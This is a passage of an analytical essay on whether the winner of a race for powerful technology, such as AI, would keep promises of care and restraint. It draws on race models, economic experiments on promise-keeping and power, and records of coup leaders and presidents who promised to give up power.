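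In Patell and Guest's model, a rival refrains from attacking first only if the chance of a type shift is no greater than its loss from a preventive war divided by its loss from being at the winner's mercy. If those losses are 20 and 100, it can accept a 20 percent chance. If leaders have a 90 percent chance of staying restrained each year, the risk passes 20 percent in the third year. To keep the risk within that limit for seven years, the yearly chance of restraint would need to be about 97 percent.

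A large enough penalty would protect the promise even from bad successors, because they too would lose by breaking it. A leader with firm principles might keep the promise even after the penalty was gone. The worst case is therefore that victory removes the penalty and ambitious people then take over.

### How racing wears down care

A racer can break a promise to be careful long before it has any power to abuse. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the first well-known model of how this happens in AI. In the model, several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses how much of it to give up for safety. The team with the most capability left wins, and the more it gave up for safety, the lower the risk of disaster. Each team also has a degree of enmity towards the others. A team with zero enmity doesn't mind who wins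 as long as the AI is safe, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

A race between two teams that know each other's capabilities shows the mechanism. Safety here is the chance of avoiding disaster. If the leader is 0.3 ahead in capability and enmity is 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level as high as 0.6 and still win. To beat it, the other team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, which would give it almost a 0.3 chance of a victory worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it gets a 0.6 chance of an outcome worth 0.5, which is also worth 0.3, so it has no reason to undercut the leader. If the leader had chosen a safety level of 0.7, the other team would have done better by undercutting it.

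In this two-team case, the highest safety level at which the leader can still win is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 0.5 and the lead shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1, that level falls from 0.6 to 0.2, and the winner runs an 80 percent risk of disaster. Amodei's plan to spend part of a lead on safety would have the same problem, because a smaller lead would leave less to spend.

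According to *Racing to the precipice*, more teams and more enmity between them can also increase the danger, especially if winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. More surprisingly, information about rivals' progress can increase it too, because a team that knows its rival is right behind knows exactly how much safety it must give up to win.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a paper published by the research organization GovAI, finds that a close race is not always the most dangerous kind. It models two states that gradually learn how a technology works. In each round, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better, if it has one. A more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both sides. Both consider a disaster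 worse than losing. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can win with no risk, so states have a reason to wait.

In this model, the effect of a gap depends on how much the states fear losing to each other and on how good the laggard's technology is:

- If enmity is very low, or the less advanced technology hardly works, both states wait until one of them has mastered it. There is no risk, whether the race is close or not.
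- If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too weak to offer much hope of winning, the laggard waits. The danger rises if it catches up, because both states then start taking risks.
- If enmity is high and the laggard's technology is fairly effective, the laggard gambles on a system it doesn't understand. The danger falls if it catches up, because it can then get the same chance of winning from a version it understands better.

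These patterns hold across a wide range of the model's settings, but not all. They also describe the safest equilibrium (a set of strategies where neither state would gain if it alone changed strategy), and real rivals might not settle on it. Still, the paper identifies the danger from a capable, frustrated runner-up, which the simpler model misses. The leader may respond by deploying its own technology early, partly to end the race before the runner-up causes a disaster.

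The two models give different results because their assumptions about knowledge differ. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, any team can be as safe as it likes by giving up capability, so the size of the winner's lead determines how much safety it can choose and still win. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a team that is behind has no safe version to fall back on until it catches up. The second model seems closer to the case of a state rushing out a weapon it barely understands, while the first is probably better for AI companies with similar skills that are deciding how many weeks to spend on testing. Like Armstrong and colleagues, Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to race is strongest when rivals are nearly level. In their model, mutual restraint also becomes easier if the winner gains less over the loser.

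Stafford and colleagues also find that a safer technology can make a race more dangerous. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.3, a state's most powerful version of the technology has some chance of causing a disaster each time the state uses it. When this chance is above about 20 percent, neither state uses its most powerful version. Between about 17 and 20 percent, both do if they draw level, and below 17 percent, both do at every stage. Cutting the risk from 21 to 19 percent would therefore raise the overall danger. Safety improvements reliably help only if they are large or if both states are already taking every risk. Reducing enmity, by contrast, never makes matters worse in the model.

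Self-interest should give a winner more reason to keep a promise to be careful than a promise not to abuse its power, because such abuse mostly harms other people. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, stresses that racers who cut corners on superintelligence endanger themselves too.

### What could keep a winner to its word

The gloomy result in Halcyon's case came from one set of numbers. Several changes to them would save the promise, even though the race is over:

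| Halcyon's position after victory | Left after breaking the promise | Value of keeping it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original numbers | 90 | 60 | Broken |
| Breaking the promise pays only 65 | 55 | 60 | Kept |
| Halcyon still needs others, so the penalty is 45 | 55 | 60 | Kept |
| Insiders would block 40% of attempts to break it | 50 | 60 | Kept |
| Halcyon values its own honesty at 35 | 55 | 60 | Kept |

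A winner may have little to gain from abusing its power. If new technology made a country rich and secure, conquering its neighbors might add very little. But this is a less reliable reason to expect a winner to keep a promise to share something scarce, such as control itself.

A winner would find it harder to dismiss its continued dependence on others. A company with the best AI would still need chips, electricity, skilled staff and a government that let it operate. Its lead might also be temporary. Suppose Halcyon thinks its rivals could recover and impose the old penalty of 50. If it puts the chance of this above 75 percent, it should keep its promise, because the average penalty then exceeds 40. Patell and Guest make the related point that frightened rivals may need a promise to last only until they catch up or find some other source of strength.

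Division inside the winner can also help it keep its promise. If Halcyon gains nothing from a blocked attempt and still loses 10, as the row about insiders assumes, the promise holds as long as staff, directors or officials would stop more than 30 percent of attempts. But division can also do harm, because a promise that is good for a country or company can be bad for the people who have to keep it. Powell describes a state in which the faction in office takes most of the country's resources and may start a war to stay there. Suppose that whichever faction is in office gets 90 percent of those resources, that war destroys a fifth of what the two states are fighting over, and that the state has an 80 percent chance of winning. The faction has a 50 percent chance of keeping office in peacetime. If winning a war would raise that to 70 percent, no settlement would be better than war for both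 the faction and the other state.

A winner that sincerely valued restraint would keep its word for as long as it held those values. Patell and Guest's model includes a restrained type of state that gains nothing from exploiting its rivals, so it needs no penalty to hold it back. Outsiders have trouble recognizing this type because an aggressive state that has not yet won also benefits from making gestures of goodwill, even ones that require sacrifice.

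The pessimistic models depend mostly on the assumption that the winner will no longer need anyone. That independence shrinks the penalty for breaking a promise, ends repeated dealings and makes any change of leadership far more dangerous. Patell and Guest themselves doubt that AI will put any state in that position. The models of power shift also assume that the shift is fast. If Halcyon's penalty fell from 50 to 10 overnight, nobody could react in time. If it fell by 3 a year, the promise would hold for three years and fail in the fourth, when the penalty reached 38. Customers and governments would have those three years to find other suppliers or pass a law, while Halcyon still had reason to listen to them.

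## Laboratory experiments on promises and power

Many real people keep their promises, at least for small sums, whereas Halcyon, the invented company, breaks its word whenever doing so leaves it better off. Economists have paid students to play games in which they can make a promise and then profit by breaking it, and most of those who promised kept their word. Researchers have also tested what happens when bargaining power moves from one player to another, and how people behave once they control what others earn.

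### Keeping a promise that costs four dollars

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) designed a game for two strangers, here called Ann and Ben. If Ann opts out, each gets $5. If she opts in, Ben can keep $14 and leave her with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die, which gives Ann $12 unless it comes up 1. If Ann gets nothing, she can't tell whether Ben kept the $14 or rolled a 1. They play only once. If Ben cared only about money, he would never roll, so Ann should opt out, even though both would get more on average if she opted in and he rolled.

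The experiment involved 230 pairs at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In some versions, Ben could first send Ann a note in his own words. Of the 48 Bens who promised to roll, 38 (79 percent) did so, which cost each of them $4. Of the 43 who could have promised but didn't, 14 (33 percent) rolled.

Part of that gap may exist because honest people are more willing to make promises. But the chance to write a note also raised the overall share of Bens who rolled, from 34 to 57 percent across two versions of the payoffs. That wouldn't have happened if notes only separated honest people from dishonest ones. Letting Ann write to Ben instead made no clear difference.

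*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* tested whether the students behaved well because the experimenters were watching. It reran the game under a double-blind procedure, which hides each player's choices from the experimenters too. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals. So some people keep a promise even when nobody could penalize them for breaking it, and the winner of a race for powerful technology might be in that situation.

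The form of the promise seems to matter a lot. In a later experiment, reported in *Broken Promises* (2008), Charness and Dufwenberg let players send either a bare promise or nothing. The players behaved much as players did when they couldn't send messages. A company that signs a standard pledge may therefore feel less bound than the students who wrote their own notes, though the experiment involved only a few dollars and may not apply to companies.

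### Guilt, or the promise itself?

Charness and Dufwenberg think people keep promises mainly to avoid guilt about disappointing someone. Suppose that for every dollar of Ann's disappointment, Ben feels guilt as bad as losing 60 cents. A roll is worth $10 to her on average. If Ben thinks she sees an 80 percent chance that he will roll, he thinks she expects $8. Leaving her with nothing would then feel as bad as losing $4.80, more than the $4 he would gain, so he rolls. If he thinks she sees a 50 percent chance, the guilt is only as bad as losing $3, and he keeps the money. On this account, a promise works by raising Ann's hopes, which makes Ben feel guiltier about letting her down.

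The evidence fits this. In all five versions of the game, Bens who rolled gave higher estimates of what the Anns expected of them than Bens who didn't roll. But people who already mean to roll may assume that others expect them to, in which case their choices explain their beliefs instead of the other way round.

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, designed an experiment to separate the two explanations. In Jena, Germany, 192 students played eight rounds with the same payoffs in euros, each time with a new partner. Partners chatted before they knew which of them would be in Ben's position, and most promised to roll. Vanberg then gave half of the Bens a different partner. These Bens knew about the switch and could read any promise their new partner had already received. The new partners didn't know about the switch, so they still expected as much as before.

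Bens who had made a promise rolled 73 percent of the time (227 of 309 decisions) when they faced the person they had promised, but only 54 percent of the time when they were switched to someone who held another person's promise. They believed that the two kinds of partner expected about the same, so guilt about expectations alone shouldn't have produced this difference. Vanberg concludes that people value keeping their own word for its own sake. Later experiments have given some support to both explanations.

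How far a racer should be trusted depends partly on why people keep promises. If they do so mainly to avoid guilt about disappointing others, a promise weakens as its audience grows more cynical, because people who never believed the winner won't be disappointed. If they do so because they value their own word, cynicism does less damage, but the promise may not outlast the person who made it. A new chief executive who inherits a predecessor's promise is somewhat like Vanberg's switched players, whose 54 percent was hardly better than the 52 percent among players who stayed with their partners and had promised nothing. The comparison is loose, because a successor usually has formal duties that these students lacked, but it suggests that a change of leaders could weaken a promise even if the new leaders were as decent as the old ones.

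### When power moves between the promise and the test

In Fearon's model of war, one player grows stronger over time. Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, turned this model into a game for 72 students. One player, the riser, proposes how to divide a dollar, and the other accepts or fights. A fight costs each of them 20 cents, and the winner takes the whole dollar in that round and every later one. The riser has a 30 percent chance of winning a fight in the first round and 70 percent afterwards.

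How much this shift matters depends on how likely the game is to continue after each round. If the chance is 70 percent, the weakening player should fight at once, whatever the offer. If it is 30 percent, the weakening player should accept any first offer of at least 73 cents. In their first run through the game, the students rejected just over half of all first offers in both versions. Once they had some experience, they rejected 63 percent when the game was likely to continue and 51 percent when it wasn't. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8 percent of the time. The difference was much clearer for generous first offers of 70 cents or more. Even in the first run, the students rejected 43 percent of these when the game was likely to continue and 24 percent when it wasn't. With experience, the figures rose to 61 and 35 percent.

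The students therefore moved in the direction the theory implies, but much less than it implies. Other experiments have found effects in the same direction. McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, used a different model and also found that risky conflict became more common as the future became more important. Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, found that conflict rose sharply when players faced a commitment problem.

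Tingley's players made no promises, so his experiment tests mistrust of a rising player but not whether that mistrust is justified. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) comes closer to the case of an actor who promises restraint while gaining power. The rising player divides 10 tokens now and announces a plan for dividing another 10 later, but is free to ignore the plan. The weakening player can fight at either stage for all 20 tokens, at a cost of 5 tokens to each side. Its chance of winning is 80 percent at first but only 30 percent later. Fighting early is therefore worth 11 tokens on average (80 percent of 20, minus 5). The rising player can hand over at most 10 tokens before power shifts, so the weakening player can match that average only by trusting the rising player to give something afterwards.

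Students in Nanjing played this game and six variations on it, for 20 rounds each:

| Version of the game | Early fights in theory | Early fights observed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 57% |
| Weakening player starts with a 70% chance of winning | 0% | 41% |
| Riser's plan is binding | 0% | 44% |
| Players chat freely before each round | 100% | 29% |
| Same partner for all 20 rounds | 100% | 37% |
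| Fighting costs each side 9 tokens | 0% | 27% |
| Fighting costs each side 1 token | 100% | 72% |

Once risers in the original game had become the stronger side, they offered an average of 0.47 of the 10 tokens. This average doesn't show how often they broke promises, because Abbink and colleagues don't report how generous the announced plans were. More than half of all first offers gave away the full 10 tokens, and a riser who had made such an offer might have promised nothing more. The students' announcements were unenforced, and they had no detectable effect on whether the other player fought.

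Letting players write freely to each other for two minutes worked much better, just as Ben's own words worked better than a bare promise. Early fights fell by about half, and many pairs appear to have agreed that the riser would give 5 tokens at each stage, which requires the riser to hand over half the tokens even after power has shifted. When the first offer was 5 tokens, the weakening player fought 66 percent of the time without chat and 31 percent with it. Some risers therefore seem to have earned trust and then honored it.

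Binding the riser to its plan helped less than it should have. In 42 percent of cases, the riser offered less than the 11 tokens that the other side could expect from fighting, so the promise was believable but too small. Binding also didn't raise the riser's average earnings, which were 3.6 tokens a round instead of 3.7, while the other player's rose from 10.2 to 11.8. With chat, the riser earned 6.4 tokens and the other player earned no less. Racers who care only about their own earnings might therefore prefer talks to binding rules, even though their rivals have more to gain from the rules.

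Players again behaved more as the theory predicts as they gained experience. Over the rounds, players whose power was rising offered less and less after the shift, and players whose power was declining became more willing to fight when the first offer was too small. Actors in a real race are practiced strategists with advisers, so they may act as the models predict more closely than students do in their first hour.

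Two of the same economists, Dong and Huang, are planning an experiment with a clear parallel in technology policy. *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026) describes a game in which economic integration makes both sides richer but also speeds up the power shift, and the declining side can use sanctions to slow it. Dong and Huang recorded their predictions in March 2026, before collecting results, which makes it harder to fit an explanation to the data afterwards.

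### What power does to people

Gaining power may also change how a winner behaves. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015), leaders decided how much they and their followers would earn. They could enrich themselves by choosing options that reduced the group's total earnings. Among the 478 participants, leaders with more followers did this more, as did leaders with a wider choice of payouts.

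In a second study, the researchers asked 240 people what they thought was fair, weeks before any of them became a leader. One option gave the leader $100 and a follower $70, and another gave them $150 and $10, according to Government Executive (2014). The vast majority agreed that the first split was fair. A leader who later chose the second gained $50, cost a follower $60 and violated that norm.

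This is probably the closest a laboratory experiment has come to testing the racer's claim that it would use power well. Honest people made fewer selfish decisions at first, but Bendahan and colleagues wrote that honesty "did not shield leaders from the corruptive effect of power." Corruption was highest among leaders who had both a lot of power and high testosterone, though that finding deserves less weight because it depends on how two factors combine in a single sample. The participants had said what was fair, but none had promised anything. Saying what is fair is a weaker commitment than a promise, and Vanberg's results suggest that the difference matters.

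DeCelles and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, found more hopeful results in a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment. They measured moral identity, roughly how central being a moral person is to someone's sense of self. People with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly when they felt powerful, while people with a strong one acted less selfishly. If this is right, power doesn't corrupt everyone, and how the winner of a race uses power depends a good deal on who wins.

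The two results conflict less than they appear to. DeCelles and colleagues studied the feeling of power, whereas Bendahan and colleagues gave people actual control over money and, in their second study, tracked what they did over time. The papers also measured different traits, moral identity and honesty respectively. The experiment with real control seems the better guide to what the winner of a race would do. Even if moral identity does protect people against the effects of power, outsiders would have to measure it in racers who have a reason to fake a good score to win trust.

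Power may work partly by changing how people think. *Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that varied the same two kinds of power and found that leaders with more followers relied less on moral principles in their reasoning. That would be a small, fast version of type shift within the same leader.

### Simulated races

Unlike these students, players in the role-playing exercise Intelligence Rising act out a race to build technology. They take charge of governments and AI companies, and facilitators decide what follows from their choices. In a published account based on 43 games over four years, the organizers describe international agreements as a recurring feature, along with difficulties in making them hold.

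That is a reasonable description of how such races might go, but it is much weaker evidence than an experiment. The facilitators noticed patterns but did not measure how often players cut corners or kept promises, so their observations can't be compared with Vanberg's 73 percent. The facilitators also decide how dangerous it is to hurry. If they believe that races end badly, players who race will tend to do badly, and later players may learn to cooperate because the facilitator thinks they should. People who volunteer for an afternoon of AI strategy probably differ from people who run AI companies, and they lose nothing real by being reckless or generous.

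An experimenter can run the same game with and without one feature, as Abbink and colleagues did with chat, and attribute any difference in results to that feature. Exercises in which facilitators improvise vary from one game to the next, so they are more useful for discovering moves that theorists left out, such as stealing a rival's model during negotiations, than for estimating how often anybody would make them.

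### From four dollars to a real victory

The stakes in these experiments are small. Ben gives up $4 to keep his word, and a riser in Nanjing who honors a promise of 5 tokens gives up one yuan, or about 15 cents. Abbink and colleagues point out that losing a few yuan is very different from losing a war between nuclear powers. Larger stakes would presumably tempt more people to break their promises, but a real winner would also have colleagues, lawyers and a reputation to think about, so nobody can calculate the real rate of promise-breaking from the laboratory rate.

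Power in these games usually lasts a few minutes, so a subject who gains it has no time to replace the people who might object, get used to being obeyed or hand over to a successor. The promises are usually just as recent. Some subjects said what was fair weeks before they led anyone, but even they had much less time to change their minds than a company that makes a promise ten years before it wins the race.

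Participants also didn't have to compete for power. A coin toss decided which side of the room would play Ben. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes another experiment, in which researchers told all 206 participants that they had achieved the best leadership score, then told half of them that they would be the boss. The bosses may have felt that they deserved the job, but they gave up nothing to get it. Someone who has spent ten years beating rivals, and risked other people's lives to do it, may feel entitled to the prize. Random assignment helps these experiments isolate the effect of power, but it also removes the years of competition that would decide who gets it.

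## Records of political leaders who promised to give up power

Many politicians and soldiers who spend years competing for power promise to give it up again. Among them, soldiers who seize a government most resemble the winner of a technological race. They have taken large risks to gain power, they command the people who could remove them, and most of them have told the country roughly when they will leave, so researchers can check whether they did.

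### What soldiers promise on the day of a coup

*Supplemental Material for Nancy Bermeo, “On Democratic Backsliding”* (Bermeo, 2016) lists the coups that took place in democracies between 1946 and 2014. It classes a coup as promissory if its leaders' formal takeover statement promised elections and an eventual return to democracy. Before 1989, 7 of 21 statements did so (Bermeo's table lists 8, but her text gives 7), compared with 11 of 13 after 1989. Six of the earlier juntas had announced that the army would remake society, and none of the later ones did.

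Yukawa, Fujita and colleagues (2023), in *Our rule is only temporary*, compared reactions to coups whose leaders did and didn't promise that military rule would be temporary. They found that the promise dampens protests at home and hostile reactions from abroad, including sanctions, but only since the end of the Cold War. The audience for these promises had changed, and it seems unlikely that soldiers suddenly became more sincere in 1989. An officer who intends to rule for life gets the same benefit from the promise as an honest one, and making it requires no immediate sacrifice.

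ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, eased its sanctions on Mali in July 2022 after the country's junta promised to hold a presidential election, according to Fox News. The junta postponed the election the following year.

Bermeo's list of eleven promissory coups after 1989 doesn't cover what happened after the promises, but the outcomes are well known. Honduras, Thailand, Mali and Guinea-Bissau held elections within about two years, and the coup leaders gave way to the winners. Madagascar took more than four years to hold its election, and the outgoing ruler's preferred candidate won. Foreign governments pressured the coup leaders in Haiti and Lesotho into letting the elected leaders return. The coup leaders in Niger and the Gambia held presidential elections and won them. Pervez Musharraf of Pakistan allowed parliamentary elections after three years but stayed in power for almost nine.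 Frank Bainimarama of Fiji promised an election for 2009 but didn't hold it until 2014, when he won.

In ten of the eleven countries, either people voted or the elected government returned within five years. But by a strict count, only four of the eleven juntas held the vote and left the result to the voters. Whether the juntas seem to have mostly kept their promises depends on whether they promised to hold an election or to give up power.

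### Elections after coups since 1960

In *Electoral Reversals*, Goemans and Marinov (2011) studied a broader set of coups, including coups against dictators and coups whose leaders had promised nothing. They checked whether a competitive election followed within five years. They counted an election as competitive if the opposition was legal, more than one party could run and the leader's own office was up for election.

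| | 1960–1990 | 1991–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of coups | 167 | 43 |
| Competitive election within five years | 25% | 74% |
| Coup leader out of power after the election | 78% | 76% |
| Sitting leader replaced by the election | 62% | 51% |

The last two rows differ because the coup leader was not always the person in office when the country voted. Multiplying the second row by the third suggests that about 56 percent of later coups led to an election within five years that left the coup leader out of power, compared with about 20 percent of earlier coups. These estimates are rough because the third row seems to include some elections held more than five years after the coup. International observers judged 82 percent of the elections they monitored in the later period to be free of fraud.

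These numbers are surprisingly good for leaders who took power by force. They don't measure how often coup leaders kept promises to give up power, because Goemans and Marinov didn't record who had made one. But most coup leaders in the later period probably had, if the democracies Bermeo studied are representative.

Goemans and Marinov think the main reason for the change was money. During the Cold War, Western governments often tolerated or even helped friendly juntas. After the Soviet Union collapsed, they began to demand elections, and American law came to require the president to suspend aid after a coup. Western aid fell by an average of 20 percent after coups in this later period, but had not changed after coups during the Cold War. In 1999, Major Daouda Malam Wanké took over Niger, where aid paid for about 80 percent of the government's operating budget. He assured the European Union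 that elections would come soon, and asked for help.

The statistics fit this account. Between 1991 and 2001, a country that depended very little on Western aid had about a 12 percent chance of holding a competitive election in any given year after a coup. For a highly dependent country, the chance was about 30 percent. At those rates, 47 percent of the first group and 83 percent of the second would hold one within five years. Before 1991, dependence on aid made no detectable difference. The estimates rest on a few dozen coups and are imprecise, with a plausible range of 19 to 42 percent a year for the highly dependent countries. But the contrast between the two periods makes it harder to argue that aid-dependent countries were always more inclined to hold elections.

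A junta that delays an election may also find it easier to keep delaying. Both before and after 1991, the chance of an election in any given year fell as time passed after the coup, though the pattern was weaker in the later period.

### Who decides to stage a coup

Pressure to hold elections affects who seizes power as well as what they do afterwards. Goemans and Marinov show this with a two-step model. A plotter first decides whether to attempt a coup and then, if it succeeds, whether to hold elections or try to stay in power without them.

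Suppose a plotter values keeping power at 1, the policies voters would choose at 0.5, and life under the present government at 0.4. Failing to take power or to hold it afterward is worth 0, and the coup has a 70 percent chance of success. If a junta has an 80 percent chance of surviving without elections, the plotter would stay in power after a successful coup, because staying is worth 0.8 on average and holding elections is worth 0.5. The coup is then worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, which is more than 0.4, so the plotter attempts it.

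Now suppose that foreign donors cut the junta's chance of surviving without elections to 40 percent. Holding elections becomes the better choice after a coup, but the coup is worth only 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so the plotter does not attempt it. A plotter who detests the present government and values it at 0.1 would still attempt the coup and then hold the election.

Some of the improvement after 1990 may therefore have come from officers who decided against a coup because they would have had to hold an election afterwards. Goemans (2014), in *A coup for democracy?*, reports that the number of coups did fall after 1992, though factors such as growing wealth and more professional armies may also have contributed. If the model is right, many of the leaders in the 74 percent had little objection to an election to begin with.

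Selection can also work the other way, because a weak state is easy to seize and its citizens and courts struggle to force a ruler out. Goemans and Marinov conclude that, as far as domestic conditions go, coups are most likely where elections afterwards are least likely.

Juntas can face pressure from mass movements as well as from foreign donors. In *Clouds with silver linings*, Dahl and Gleditsch (2023) studied coups around the world and found that changes towards and away from democracy both become more likely afterwards. The direction depends heavily on whether a mass movement is already under way. A coup during one tends to lead to democratic change, while a successful coup without one tends to make a country less democratic. Generals who take power during a mass movement need the protesters to support them, or at least to stop protesting. This is compatible with the aid-based explanation,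 since in both cases people outside the junta can still hurt it.

### Seven African juntas since 2020

Goemans and Marinov's data end in 2004, and later cases of military rule in West and Central Africa are much less encouraging. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face à l'envoyée de l'ONU, le Burkina Faso défend la position de* (2026) gives the postponed dates for Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, and Thurston's *Will We See the Gabon Model in the Central Sahel?* compares those countries with Chad and Gabon. allAfrica's *Guinée* covers Guinea. The newest case is Guinea-Bissau, where the junta put off its election in the last week of November 2026.

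| Country and coup | What the junta promised | What happened | Did the coup leader stand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mali, August 2020 | Elections within 18 months | Two postponements, then a five-year mandate in 2025, renewable without a vote | No election yet |
| Chad, April 2021 | Elections within 18 months | Election in May 2024 | Yes, and won with 61% |
| Guinea, September 2021 | Civilian rule, later set for the end of 2024 | Election in December 2025 | Yes, and won with over 86% |
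| Burkina Faso, September 2022 | Elections by mid-2024 | Delay to 2029, then no plan for elections at all | No election yet |
| Niger, July 2023 | Civilian rule by 2026 | A 2025 charter allowing five more years, renewable | No election yet |
| Gabon, August 2023 | Elections by August 2025 | Election in April 2025 | Yes, and won with over 90% |
| Guinea-Bissau, November 2025 | Elections in December 2026 | Delay to November 2028 | No election yet |

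None of the seven juntas has handed power to anyone outside its own circle. (The table leaves out Sudan, which has since fallen into civil war.) Three of the seven held elections, and the coup leader won each one. In Goemans and Marinov's later period, about three-quarters of post-coup elections left the coup leader out of power.

After Mali's 2020 coup, the junta promised elections for early 2022, and an interim president and prime minister began preparing them. In May 2021, Colonel Assimi Goïta removed both in a second coup, as the Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Mali* recounts. Goïta then promised an election for February 2024 and later postponed it indefinitely for "technical reasons". The officers had also promised not to seek office once civilian rule returned, according to allAfrica's *Mali Junta Hints End to Military Rule*. In 2025, a constitutional revision removed the rule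 that barred Goïta from standing, as allAfrica's *Mali's Military Leader Is Consolidating Power. Why This Is Dangerous* explains. The junta also dissolved every political party, which would leave him few organized rivals if he stood.

Captain Ibrahim Traoré of Burkina Faso took power from another officer who had staged a coup eight months earlier. *Burkina Faso's Cancelled Democracy* (Firmin, 2026) reports that Traoré promised elections by June 2024. A year after taking power, he added the condition that the country first be safe enough for everyone to vote. In April 2026 he told journalists that "democracy isn't for us", as Reuters reported in *Forget democracy, Burkina Faso military leader Traore says*.

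The condition had some basis, since Islamist insurgents have killed thousands of people in the region and nobody could easily run a polling station in a town they control. But Traoré alone judged whether Burkina Faso was safe enough for elections. He had also seized power on the grounds that he would defeat the insurgents, so his failure to defeat them became his reason for staying. A conditional commitment means very little if the person who made it decides whether the condition has been met and benefits when it hasn't.

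In August 2026, Burkina Faso's foreign minister told a United Nations envoy that if the leaders of the three Sahel states had wanted power for themselves, they could have held quick elections and stayed on legally. He is right that they could have, as the rulers of Chad, Guinea and Gabon did. But Thurston lists several advantages that a power-hungry officer might see in not holding elections. Rivals are left guessing, no surprise challenger can emerge from a campaign, and constitutional term limits don't start to run. The officer can also still hold an election later, when the moment looks favorable.

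General Brice Oligui Nguema of Gabon kept his promise about the date of the election, which he held four months early. He kept his promise to return power to civilians only if a general who leaves the army to become president counts as a civilian. Mamadi Doumbouya of Guinea more clearly broke his word. He had said soldiers were not there to stay, then won an election that did not include the main opposition parties.

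Guinea-Bissau's military government announced on 26 November 2026 that it would delay the December elections, exactly a year after the coup and weeks before the vote was due. The promise to hold elections in December counts as openly revised because the date had not yet arrived, but the promise of a one-year transition is broken. allAfrica's *Guinea-Bissau Junta Pushes Elections to 2028, Extending Rule By Two Years* reports that the government said it lacked the technical, material and financial conditions for a credible vote. That may well be true, but the government had managed to hold a referendum in August, in which voters approved stronger presidential powers. In October it had also barred the president it overthrew, who intended to run, from coming home.

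### Why these juntas felt able to stay

If juntas held elections in the 1990s because they depended on Western aid, they should hold fewer once they can get help elsewhere. Goemans notes that coup leaders after the Cold War could no longer turn to the Soviet Union instead. Mali now has Russian troops, and Niger and Burkina Faso have also moved closer to Russia.

Western governments have also demanded less of military rulers. Leonardo Villalón, who studies the Sahel at the University of Florida, says in The World's *The future of Burkina Faso’s democracy is in question* (2026) that military rulers once had to talk about democracy. He thinks Traoré can now stop pretending to support it, partly because the United States has signaled that promoting democracy in the region is no longer a priority. Human Rights Watch's *Niger* (2026) criticizes the United States, Russia, Türkiye and Italy for offering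 Niger security cooperation without adequate human rights conditions.

The juntas have also learned from each other. In *How does Mali's President Assimi Goïta Survive?*, Thurston argues that Goïta pioneered a kind of transition that never ends, and that his example clearly encouraged the rulers of Burkina Faso and Niger. After Goïta defied ECOWAS and Western governments and stayed in power, the next junta had good reason to expect a smaller penalty.

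Some coup leaders run for president and others don't. Thurston's tentative explanation is that the leaders in Chad and Gabon ran because they were insiders. Mahamat Déby succeeded his father in Chad, and Oligui is a cousin of the president he overthrew in Gabon, so both could rely on an existing ruling network to win an election. Doumbouya's later election win in Guinea complicates this explanation, because he didn't belong to the deposed president's family.

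This evidence fits the view that outside pressure matters, but only weakly supports it. The seven juntas are neighbors and copy one another, so they count as fewer than seven independent cases. War, disappointment with elected governments and anger at France changed at the same time as the sources of aid, so it is hard to tell how much each mattered in a country like Mali.

### Soldiers who did leave

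General Salou Djibo seized power in Niger in February 2010, oversaw a new constitution and elections, and handed over to the elected president in April 2011. He had overthrown President Mamadou Tandja, who had rewritten the constitution to stay in office beyond his second term. In Goemans and Marinov's terms, an election gave the plotters much of what they had wanted from the coup. Niger also depended heavily on Western aid.

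Djibo also had a less noble reason to give up power. Goemans points out that he secured immunity for himself and his fellow plotters before the vote. Leaving office can be very dangerous for somebody who took it by force. Dahl and Gleditsch cite figures from Miller, another political scientist, showing that about 37 percent of leaders who lose power by irregular means, such as a coup, end up in prison or dead within a year, compared with 2 percent of those who leave in the regular way.

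A ruler who fears being overthrown has a selfish reason to leave through an election if the winner won't send him to prison. Even an amnesty may not protect him fully. In May 2012, Mali's parliament passed one for the soldiers who had staged that year's coup under Captain Amadou Sanogo. But in November 2013, a few months after voters elected a new president, the authorities arrested Sanogo over the disappearance and killing of rival soldiers.

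Mali also had a coup leader who gave up power. Amadou Toumani Touré led a coup in 1991, after Moussa Traoré's government had fired on protesters, then organized elections and left office the following year. Dahl and Gleditsch would expect this outcome, since huge crowds had already demanded democracy and would have been hard to refuse. Touré benefited from his restraint when voters elected him president ten years later, but Sanogo's soldiers overthrew him in 2012.

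Burma appears twice in Bermeo's list. General Ne Win took power in 1958, promised to return it, and did so in 1960 after an election that his preferred party lost. In 1962 he seized power again, this time without promising anything, and ruled for decades. Anyone assessing the first promise in 1961 would have been right to count it as kept, but Ne Win still controlled the army and could use it to retake power.

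### Presidents at the end of their terms

Presidents who reach a constitutional term limit face a milder test of whether they will give up power. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, studied 234 incumbents in 106 countries since 2000. About a third of those who reached their term limit tried to stay in power.

None of these leaders simply ignored the constitution. Most tried to amend it. Others proposed a new constitution, asked a court to reinterpret the term limit, delayed elections or chose a successor they hoped to control. Courts stopped few of these attempts, and those that failed usually did so because of widespread popular resistance.

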